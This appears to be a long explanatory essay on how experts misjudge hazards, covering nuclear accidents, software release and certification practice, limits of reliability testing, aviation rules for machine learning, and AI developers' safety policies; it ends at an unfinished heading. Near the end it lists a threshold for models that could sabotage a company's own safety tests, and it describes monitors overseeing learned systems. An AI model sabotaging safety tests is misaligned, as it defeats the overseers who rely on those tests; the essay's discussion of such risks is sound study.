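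President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that applicants for a licence didn't have to analyse accidents in which two systems failed independently, because the rules used a single-failure criterion. It also found that specialists had persistently assumed engineers could make a plant safe enough to be "people-proof".

In September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the crew there also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power, and the crew noticed the valve in time. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors warned that operators elsewhere needed new instructions, but the operators at Three Mile Island never received them.

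The containment worked. According to Visualizing Energy, the two million people in the area received an average radiation dose of about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray. But for months, specialists wrongly assumed that none of the core had melted.

### Chernobyl: a shutdown that raised the power

Soviet scientists told a meeting in Vienna in 1986 that the Chernobyl operators had caused the explosion by breaking rules. INSAG, the advisory panel that coined "safety culture" in its report on that meeting, found the account plausible. According to Nuclear Engineering International, many nuclear professionals abroad did too, and they also pointed out how different the Soviet reactor was from their own.

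In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, INSAG concluded that some actions it had earlier called violations were not violations. No rule had forbidden running the reactor at very low power, though one should have, and the chief engineer had authorised the crew to switch off the emergency cooling for the test.

The panel now put more weight on the design, especially the control rods. Each rod had graphite hanging below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a rod dropped from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the reaction there could speed up for a few seconds. In certain conditions, the emergency shutdown would therefore raise the power before lowering it.

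Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered this in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised to correct it, but made no changes. INSAG found that many people had apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. Almost exactly those conditions occurred on 26 April 1986. The crew's attempt to shut the reactor down was probably decisive in destroying it, although nobody knows for certain what started the power surge.

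INSAG still held the operators partly responsible. When they couldn't reach the power level the test required, they changed the test on the spot, with nearly all the control rods pulled out. But the figure they needed to see the danger came from a computer 50 metres from the control desk, which took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it. They also thought the limit on that figure was meant only to keep the power evenly spread through the core, and nobody had taught them that it kept the reactor stable too.

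Two workers died in the Chernobyl explosion, and 28 more died of radiation sickness. According to UN scientists, the radiation later caused about 5,000 thyroid cancers in people who were children or teenagers at the time.

### Davis-Besse: a leak that somebody would surely notice

Davis-Besse had a second, different near miss that lasted for years. Operators add boric acid to the cooling water to help control the reaction. If the water seeps through a crack in the top of the reactor vessel and evaporates, it leaves behind acid that can corrode the steel.

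Specialists knew this, and in 1993 the industry considered whether such a leak could cause extensive corrosion. It judged that unlikely because staff would detect the leak first, and the NRC agreed, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. The reasoning was sensible as long as someone cleaned off the deposits and looked underneath, but nobody did so properly at Davis-Besse. Nuclear Engineering International reported that NRC inspectors later found evidence of corrosion from 1998 or earlier. In 2000, one of the NRC's resident inspectors saw a picture of rust and acid on the vessel head.

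After cracks appeared at similar plants, NRC staff wanted Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection. The owner, FirstEnergy, said it could safely run until the end of March 2002. According to the anti-nuclear group NIRS, the NRC shelved the shutdown order and accepted a shutdown on 16 February. The inspection found a hole about 10 by 13 centimetres across that went through the carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining 9.5 millimetres thick still held back the high-pressure water, and the NRC notes that the lining was not designed for that. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and depended on its emergency systems.

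The NRC's own task force concluded that the damage at Davis-Besse was preventable and blamed the NRC as well as the plant's owner and the industry. Senior managers accepted all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations to the NRC, according to the agency's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

### Fukushima: a wave above the calculation

Designers at Fukushima first planned for a tsunami of about 3 metres, and the owner, TEPCO, later raised this to just under 6. The main reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated that a wave could exceed 15 metres there, but managers asked for more study instead of building defences. Japanese guidance for designers was also not to plan for a long loss of all power, because crews were expected to restore it soon.

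In March 2011 a wave of roughly 14 metres flooded nearly all the backup generators at once. This was a common-cause failure like that of the two emergency pumps, but on a much larger scale. One generator, which stood on higher ground and was cooled by air instead of seawater, kept running and saved two of the six reactors.

The Japanese parliament's inquiry reported in 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made and that its causes were foreseeable. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and found that the regulators had come to serve the industry they were supposed to control.

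Specialists elsewhere tend to explain such accidents away. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* lists the usual replies: we don't build our reactors that way, we don't operate them that way, and we understand the physics. Each reply may be true, but it doesn't show whether a plant has other weaknesses. French or American engineers, for example, could truthfully say that their control rods had no such fault and still learn nothing about their own sea walls.

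In all four cases, somebody competent had seen an important part of the danger in advance. An engineer had written a warning memo, staff at Ignalina had reported the problem with the control rods, NRC staff had asked for the shutdown, and TEPCO's engineers had calculated the height of the wave. None of them could get a decision in time. Experts can therefore misjudge hazards in their own field, even when they have decades of training and somebody already has the evidence. Their institutions do catch some of these errors. At Davis-Besse, a compulsory inspection caught one before the lining gave way. It is hard to know how many they catch, because most of these successes end in a routine repair.

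### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that even better institutions could not prevent every disaster. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote in the wake of Three Mile Island, he said that two properties make occasional disasters unavoidable in some technologies. One is complexity, which means that the parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. The other is tight coupling, which means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to work out what is happening. A badly run hospital laundry may be as confusing as a reactor, but its staff can stop work while they find the problem.

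Perrow also doubted that extra safety equipment always helps, since it adds complexity. In 1966 a fuel melt damaged an experimental reactor near Monroe, Michigan (one of those that Rose and Sweeting left out), after a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant. Designers had added the plate late in the project as a safety measure.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts approached the question from the other end. They studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and the power grid. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises the five traits that Karl Weick and two colleagues drew from this work. High-reliability organisations

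- worry constantly about failure, and take a long quiet period as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough,
- distrust simple explanations,
- always have some people who know exactly what the system is doing at that moment,
- practise improvising when something surprises them, and
- let the person with the right knowledge decide, whatever that person's rank, and let anyone stop the work.

Both theories are hard to test. The high-reliability researchers chose organisations that had succeeded, and might have found the same habits in some that failed. Perrow didn't say how often accidents should happen, so even forty years without one at a plant wouldn't disprove his theory.

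Scott Sagan, a political scientist, looked for a case that would test the two schools against each other. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he examined the American nuclear weapons system, which seemed to offer strong support for the high-reliability school because it had plenty of money, strict discipline and no accidental nuclear explosion. He found many more close calls in the archives than he had expected. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, radar operators confused by a test tape reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. Sagan also found that commanders had often played down such events or kept them secret, which made them hard to learn from.

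He concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow better, and he was probably right about the learning. Still, there was no accidental war. High-reliability habits may well make accidents very rare without eliminating them, which is a good result when the accident is one a country can survive.

### How a warning becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how capable people can get used to a danger. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber rings meant to seal it.

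The engineers had known about the damage to the rings for years. The design did not allow for any, but after a flight in 1981 they found that hot gas had eroded one of the rings. They investigated, calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. More damage followed on later flights. Each safe return seemed to confirm the calculation, so slightly worse damage did not seem like a new problem. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

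She found that hardly anyone had broken a rule. The engineers wrote reports, held reviews and followed procedure. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the cold would stiffen the rings. They couldn't prove it from the data they had, and managers overruled them. The people who wanted to wait had to prove that the launch was unsafe, which is the reverse of the conservative bias that INPO asks for.

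The same process seems to have happened with the boric acid at Davis-Besse. The white crust would have alarmed a newcomer, but it had also been there at the previous shutdown, and the reactor had run normally since.

### Did things improve after 1979?

After Three Mile Island, plants got their own simulators and risk assessments, along with new emergency instructions, and the industry set up INPO. Wheatley and colleagues looked for the effect of these changes in 174 accidents since 1946, including some in mines, fuel factories and transport. They measured each accident in dollars, adding $6 million for every death. Accidents costing at least $20 million became less frequent per operating reactor, and their median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards.

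The largest accidents, however, became larger. Since 1980, an accident ten times as expensive has been only about three and a half times as rare. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60 per cent of all the damage in the list. The average past loss is therefore almost useless as a forecast, because the next accident could cost more than all the earlier ones together. In 2015 Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50 per cent chance of another accident on the scale of Fukushima, or worse, within 50 years.

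They admit that part of the fall in the median may not be real, since plants probably began to report more small events after 1979. Rose and Sweeting found that the yearly chance of a known incident at a reactor fell from 1 in 100 in 1963 to 1 in 250 in 2010, but they found no clear sign of learning after the earliest years when they used a shorter list of accidents. The United States had 54 accidents on the longer list, compared with about 15 expected from the rate in other countries, so either American plants were worse or Americans were more open about their mistakes.

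Nuclear safety has probably improved for ordinary accidents, but this is much less certain for the rare, enormous ones. Nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to safety culture, because equipment, training and regulations changed in the same years.

### What caution costs

Some critics think the industry has been too careful, because reactors replace other power stations that also kill people. The World Nuclear Association, which has an obvious interest, points out that several hundred people die in coal mines every year. Air pollution kills far more. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that pollution from European coal power caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, and pollution from gas about 3.

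A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 80 per cent of the time produces about 7 terawatt-hours a year. If a safety review delays it by a year and coal fills the gap, the delay costs

7 × 25 = about 175 lives.

If gas fills the gap, the toll is about 20 deaths. Nobody investigates these deaths as they would a nuclear accident. New nuclear construction slowed sharply worldwide after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2010), so the total number of deaths could be very large. However, high building costs and cheap gas also stopped many reactors.

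Emergency measures can also cause deaths. According to Visualizing Energy, about 165,000 people left the area around Fukushima, and more than 2,200 of them died from effects of the move such as exhaustion, hospital closures and suicide. The Japanese government has acknowledged one death from radiation. The two numbers can't be compared directly, because some evacuees would have received harmful doses if they had stayed. But for many frail patients, being rushed out of hospital was clearly more dangerous than staying indoors for a few more days.

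The critics have a strong case that excessive caution leads to deaths. It is harder to tell from their figures which precautions are excessive, because nuclear power's death toll is low partly because of the precautions. Some precautions also do far more harm than others. Delaying a new reactor for years may lead to hundreds of deaths, whereas TEPCO could have moved a few generators uphill at Fukushima with little loss of electricity.

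## Why is most software released first and corrected later, and what changes when its failure could kill?

Software companies must also weigh caution against delay, and for most products a quick release is the better choice. If a photo app shows the wrong date on some pictures, a few users complain and an engineer fixes it that afternoon. Three months of extra checking might have caught the mistake, but everyone would have waited that long for the new version and any security fixes in it.

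### Small changes and a quick way back

An engineer at a large internet company usually changes a few lines at a time, so there is little code to search if something breaks. Automated tests check within minutes that existing features still work. They miss many faults because people write tests for the mistakes they can think of, so the company then releases the change to perhaps 1 per cent of users and watches for errors before releasing it to everyone else. Engineers call this canarying, after the canaries that miners used to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends it for shipping software as fast as possible while still meeting reliability targets.

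When something unexpected happens during a release, Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* tells engineers to "roll back first and diagnose afterward". Restoring the old version may take a minute, so users don't have to wait the days it may take to find the cause. Engineers explain the failure later in a written review. According to notes on the *Google SRE Book*, the company's reliability handbook, these reviews look for faults to fix and avoid blaming anyone. People who expect punishment hide their mistakes, which is much the same reason INSAG had for treating errors at nuclear plants as lessons.

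Google's engineers also decide in advance how much failure to accept, and call that amount the error budget. It is whatever the reliability target leaves over. A 30-day month has

30 × 24 × 60 = 43,200 minutes,

so a service with a target of 99.9 per cent may fail for a thousandth of that time, or 43.2 minutes. With a target of 99.99 per cent it gets 4.32 minutes. A team with most of its budget left can release changes freely. A team that has used it up normally stops adding features and works on reliability. Google's *Embracing Risk* holds that a service should be "no more reliable than it needs to be", so a team that never touches its budget is probably moving too slowly.

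Releasing to a few users first makes the budget last much longer. Suppose a faulty change breaks the service completely for anyone who has it, and engineers need 30 minutes to notice and reverse it. If every user has the change, the mistake uses 30 of the 43.2 minutes. If 1 per cent have it, the mistake uses the equivalent of 0.3 minutes, and the company could make 144 such mistakes in a month without exceeding its budget.

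All this is rational as long as failures are minor, visible and reversible. A wrong date on a photo meets all three conditions. A payroll program that underpays people by a few pence is easy to correct, but the error may go unnoticed for years. If a program deletes photos, people notice only after the photos are gone. The budget doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it measures how long failures last and not the harm they do. A pacemaker that worked 99.9 per cent of the time over a month could stop for 43 minutes in a row. Google's handbook says that 100 per cent is the wrong target for basically everything, but it makes exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes.

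### CrowdStrike: 78 minutes

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the core of Windows and starts with the machine, so a fault there can crash the whole computer. In 2024 the company released new versions of the program in stages. The program also used small files that told it what to look for. CrowdStrike sent these out much more quickly, and to all its customers at once, because attackers keep changing their methods. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) describes the release of one of these files on 19 July 2024 as "part of regular operations".

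The fault dated from February, when CrowdStrike added a new type of rule to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate, as The Hacker News (2024) reported. A rule of this type had 21 fields, but the code that applied it supplied only 20 values. According to Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update*, testers missed this partly because the early rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never needed a value for it. The July file required a particular value there. The program tried to read it from memory past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking program for such files had let this one through because it also assumed that 21 values would be supplied.

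More than 8 million Windows computers crashed, restarted and crashed again, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Their owners included airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which is less than the downtime that a 99.9 per cent availability target allows over two months. But this did not help computers that crashed before they could download the correction. In many cases somebody had to go to the machine, start it in a special mode and delete the file by hand. About 99 per cent of Windows machines were back online on 29 July, ten days after the outage, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

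Quick releases are safe when engineers can respond to a failure by first rolling back to the previous version, but that remedy had stopped working. A spare computer running the same program didn't help either, just as a second emergency pump doesn't help when both pumps have the wrong grease.

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) records that the company afterwards added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list, and hired two outside firms to review its code and release process. The company also began to release these files in stages too. A first stage of 1 per cent would have crashed roughly 80,000 computers instead of 8 million. Staging makes the last customers wait longer for protection against a new attack, but an hour's wait seems well worth it for a file that could disable a hospital's computers.

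### How software gets permission to control an aircraft or a reactor

Engineers who write software for aircraft start by assessing the harm it could do. Their standard is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA published in 2011 with its European counterpart EUROCAE. It sorts software into five levels, from A, for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and for 30 of them the work must be checked by someone who didn't do it.

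The central demand is traceability. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes how developers must link what the software does to written requirements and show by testing that it meets each one. They should also be able to name the requirement that any line of code serves, and they must remove or justify code that serves none.

At level A the tests must also show that every condition in a decision matters. Suppose a program may open an engine's thrust reverser, which slows the plane after landing, only if the wheels carry weight *and* the pilot has pulled the lever. Three tests are enough:

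- with weight and lever, the reverser opens,
- with the lever but no weight, it stays shut, and
- with weight but no lever, it stays shut.

Comparing the first test with each of the others shows that each of the two conditions can change the outcome by itself. For a decision with ten conditions, this method needs at least 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in factories, refineries and elsewhere, has four safety integrity levels. At level 4, the strictest, a system that acts only in emergencies must fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them. For software at this level, the standard "highly recommends" formal methods, in which engineers write the requirements in mathematical language and prove things about them. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended method must explain why, and an independent organisation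 must assess the result.

For nuclear plants, IEC 60880 covers only the software that does the most important jobs, such as shutting the reactor down or starting the emergency cooling. It requires simple programs that behave predictably and a verification team managed separately from the designers. Developers also have to analyse how one software fault might defeat several protection channels at once. The ideal program reads the sensors, compares the readings with fixed limits, votes on whether to shut down, and repeats these steps in the same order every time.

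Neither the aviation software standard DO-178C nor the nuclear standard IEC 60880 contains a method for calculating how often a program will fail. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. For software, they accept evidence that it was developed carefully, presumably because nobody can measure whether it meets the strictest targets.

### The limit of testing

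Suppose a reactor's protection program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time it is needed. It passes any single test with a probability of 0.9999, so it would still have a 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, chance of passing 10,000 independent tests in a row.

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the program is better than this, the testers need so many tests that a program failing 1 time in 10,000 would pass them all less than 5 per cent of the time:

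0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 = 29,956.

That is about 30,000 tests without a failure. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a close estimate, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table assumes that each test, such as a simulated pipe break, takes ten minutes on one test rig.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Time on one rig |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 3 weeks |
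| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 7 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | nearly 6 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 | 57 years |

Extra rigs shorten the wait, so testing for 1 in 10,000 is quite practical. For an airliner's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the testers would need 3 billion hours without one, which would take a thousand rigs about 340 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), and concluded that nobody can establish rates that low by testing.

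The calculation also assumes that no test fails and that the tests are representative. If one test fails and the testers leave the program alone, they need about 47,400 tests in total instead of 30,000. If they correct the program, it is a new program, and strictly they should start again from zero. Representative tests present situations about as often as they will occur in service. Passing 30,000 tests of pipe breaks is little evidence that the program can handle a flood. Choosing a representative sample requires knowing in advance what the plant will encounter, and the designers of Fukushima were wrong about that.

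In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London published *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that someone who knows only that a program has run for some time without failing should give it only about even odds of running for the same time again. A thousand hours without failure are a reason to expect perhaps another thousand, but not a billion. Good design and careful staff are evidence too, but Littlewood and Strigini found no sound way to derive from them a failure rate as low as one per billion hours.

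Airliners have flown under computer control since the 1980s, and accidents in which certified code failed to meet its requirements are extremely rare. The software may well meet the billion-hour limit, but the regulator can't know this when it signs the certificate.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

If one program can't be shown to fail less than once in a million demands, two programs together might meet that target. Separate teams would write the programs, testing would show that each fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000, and either program could shut down the reactor. If the failures are independent, both programs will fail on fewer than 1 demand in a million, and the testing takes weeks instead of decades.

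John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986. They asked 27 students at two American universities to work separately from the same specification and write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They accepted each program only after it had passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million more cases.

The programs were good individually. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 got more than 99.9 per cent of the cases right. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent, and in two of those cases eight programs failed.

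The students hadn't copied from each other. They had found the same parts of the problem hard, mostly awkward bits of geometry, and gone wrong there in various ways. An invented example shows how much this matters. Say that 1 input in 100 is tricky, that each program fails on a tenth of the tricky inputs, and that neither fails on the easy ones. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000 overall. The chance that both fail is

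0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000,

which is a hundred times the 1 in a million that independence would give. A second program is still worth having, because it cuts failures by a factor of ten. It just doesn't deliver the factor of a thousand that its owner would like to claim.

Supporters of the method objected to the experiment. Algirdas Avižienis, who had pioneered the method, thought that professional teams under stricter rules would produce more varied programs. That may be true, and students writing a small program do work differently from a reactor supplier. But a later NASA experiment with 20 programs also found more shared failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently, and a regulator approving a reactor can't assume that the next set of teams will do better.

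This result is one reason nuclear regulators became wary of digital protection systems. Four protection channels that run the same program can all fail because of one mistake in it, and four separately written programs may still share a flaw. In 1993 the NRC adopted a policy that required applicants to show the plant could survive such a shared failure, or else to install a different kind of backup. Thirty years later it gave applicants more freedom to use risk calculations in making their case. At Sizewell B in England, which started up in 1995, the computer-based protection system has a backup that uses no software.

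### Therac-25: the interlocks that came off

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died of their injuries. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed what happened in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons, or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. In March 1986 an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it within eight seconds. The program was still setting the magnets and did not register part of the correction. The screen showed the right treatment, but the strong beam hit the patient with no target in the way, delivering roughly a hundred times the intended dose. The machine stopped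 and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain. The operator was used to messages like this and pressed the key to proceed, so the beam fired again.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same software error but hurt nobody, because separate protective circuits blocked the beam and blew a fuse. AECL left these circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on the computer, partly because the old software seemed to have a good record. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors, yet it put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion.

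When hospitals reported burns, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused them. After a second accident at Tyler, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault by typing fast enough. An expert in medical physics caught the software error, but only because he didn't believe the manufacturer, and too late for two patients. AECL told hospitals to disable the key that operators used for corrections. In January 1987 a patient in Yakima, Washington, received an overdose because of a different mistake in the program. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the program skip a safety check.

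Correcting one mistake at a time would have been reasonable for a photo app, but on the Therac-25 an injury revealed each mistake, and the users had no second layer of protection while they waited for the next correction.

### The 737 MAX: software that met its requirements

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they made its nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the tail. On 29 October 2018 a sensor that measures the angle of the wings to the air failed on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the plane crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

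The code did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were bad. The aircraft had two of these sensors, and MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had raised the amount by which MCAS could move the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees at a time, and some engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, assessed the aircraft without knowing this. A reviewer who followed DO-178C faithfully, tracing each line of code to its requirement, could have approved all of it.

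Boeing also relied on competent people to catch the error. It assumed that pilots would recognise a faulty MCAS and react within about four seconds, so it rated the hazard as less than catastrophic. But it had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the crews in the accidents faced several other alarms at the same time. According to a 2020 report by the transportation committee of the House of Representatives, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing was promising airlines that their pilots wouldn't need expensive simulator training for the new model, so it had a strong reason to treat MCAS as a minor addition. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees.

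After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more over its lifetime if nobody corrected the fault. The agency followed the usual practice in software, which is to keep a product in service until the correction is ready. It reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the planes fly while Boeing wrote new software, and the second crash came four and a half months after the first.

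### Machine learning meets the aviation rules

Most current AI comes from machine learning, in which a computer adjusts the numbers in a model until the model's answers fit a large set of examples. A common kind of model is a neural network, which passes its input through layers of simple calculations. Nobody writes the rule that such a network uses to recognise a runway, so an inspector can't trace the rule to a requirement.

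*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a problem with applying the DO-178C checks to neural networks. The thoroughness of testing is usually measured by how much of the program the tests have run. In a neural network nearly every part is active for every input, so a developer can score 100 per cent with a single test and learn almost nothing from it. The FAA concedes on its *Technical Discipline* page that traditional design assurance can't show such systems to be safe.

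European and American regulators have responded by keeping machine learning out of the most safety-critical software. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, will at first refuse it in software at levels A and B. The FAA wants to begin with simple, less critical functions and with models that stay fixed once they are in use. It warns in its roadmap that a model that keeps learning in flight may adapt "in a manner that degrades performance" (quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics, *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*).

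The limits of testing may explain why the line falls below level B. At level C, where a failure would mean discomfort and extra work for the crew but probably no deaths, the maximum failure rate is usually about 1 in 100,000 flight hours. Showing this by tests alone takes 300,000 hours, or about four months on a hundred rigs. At level B the maximum rate is usually a hundred times lower, and testing on the same hundred rigs would take 34 years. Developers of conventional software make up for the testing they can't do with traceability and careful reading of the code, but these checks no longer work for a neural network.

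An international committee is writing their replacement, a standard known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a first edition limited to level C and below, and to fixed models trained on examples labelled with the right answers. The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish it in June 2026.

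EASA has been writing rules at the same time. In its guidance, it asks applicants to state the conditions in which a model will work, show that the training and test data cover them, and estimate how well the model will do on new inputs. The aim is to control distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was tested and those in which it is used. For example, a network that learned to find runways in summer pictures may do badly in snow. Applicants also have to record which data produced each version of the model, so that investigators can consult the records after an accident.

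In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, a set of detailed specifications. It covers AI that assists people and AI that works alongside them (Aviación al Día, 2025, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*). The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its replies by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the general text to particular fields such as aircraft design. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends to models that learn by trial and error and to operations with no human present, though only as a basis for discussion.

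EASA doesn't assume that a pilot or controller will make up for a weak model. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that users may trust a system too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants applicants to show that the human role is realistic both in normal operation and when things go wrong. The same check would have been useful for Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

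The FAA has written less general guidance and learns from individual applications. Its first notable case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests the best cruising altitude. Collins deliberately chose a level D function, since the pilot can ignore the suggestion and a poor one mostly wastes fuel. The company described the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed in writing what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. Cofer works for Collins, so Bezzecchi and colleagues have a connection to the project whose success they describe. The case shows that a learned program can get through the process, but it was an easy one.

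The two agencies also disagree about what to examine. ED-324 concentrates on how developers build a model, while the FAA wants more evidence about the finished model, such as how much its answers change when an input changes slightly. The Therac-25 and 737 MAX accidents suggest that regulators need both, and that they should also closely examine the requirements. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the agencies agreed in June 2026 to regularly review their joint work on approvals and cockpit automation.

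One way to use a model that nobody can fully verify is to have a simpler program monitor it and take over when necessary. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US government research report (2026), examines this method, which engineers call run-time assurance. For example, the learned program flies the route while a conventional program monitors height and speed, and takes over if the aircraft gets too close to a limit. Developers can then apply the strict checks to the small program. They still have to know which limits to monitor, and the takeover has to come early enough to work.

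These rules cover aircraft and certified equipment, but the FAA has moved faster with its own planning tools. In May 2026 its head, Bryan Bedford, described a system called SMART that will use machine learning to predict air traffic and adjust schedules and routes in advance. Three companies built competing versions, and he said their picture of the airspace was at "about a 96% confidence level", according to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026). That would be far too low for a program that had to keep two aircraft apart by itself, but it may be adequate for planning next month's schedule, provided controllers can still cope when the plan is wrong. In October, Democrats on the House transportation committee asked for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how the FAA had assessed the risks of its new AI tool for air traffic (Johnsson, *Democratic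 lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*, 2026). By November the FAA had used SMART to monitor a test flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket, and it was considering AI for its own certification work, according to Daleo's *Bedford* (2026).

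## How do AI developers decide that a model is safe enough to release?

In the United States and Europe, an AI developer decides for itself whether to release a frontier model, under a safety policy that it wrote and can change. It doesn't need a regulator's permission, whereas an aircraft maker has to satisfy the FAA or EASA before passengers can fly with its new software.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the Claude models, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the models behind ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers Gemini. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

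### Thresholds of ability

Nuclear engineers list accidents and estimate how often each will happen. AI developers start from what a model can do. They set capability thresholds, which are descriptions of abilities dangerous enough to call for stronger protection. Anthropic has four, for models that could

- significantly help people with basic technical training to make a chemical or biological weapon,
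- stand in for the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon of this kind,
- sabotage important work, such as the company's own safety tests, because people rely on the models and give them wide access, or
- do the work of a large, first-rate research team, or greatly speed it up, above all in AI research.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of capability, High and Critical, in each area the company tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains, for example, that a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity could find unknown flaws in secure systems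 by itself. Google DeepMind also defines levels of capability at which a model needs extra protection.

Most of these thresholds depend on judgment, so two careful people could test the same model and disagree about whether it "significantly" helps a biology student. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is more exact. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles its earlier rate and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

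Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes the training methods three times as efficient. Together these give

3 × 3 = 9 times as much effective computing power.

Two years of ninefold increases give 9 × 9 = 81 times as much. A company has therefore doubled its rate when it achieves an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one.

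### Tests, and how they can mislead

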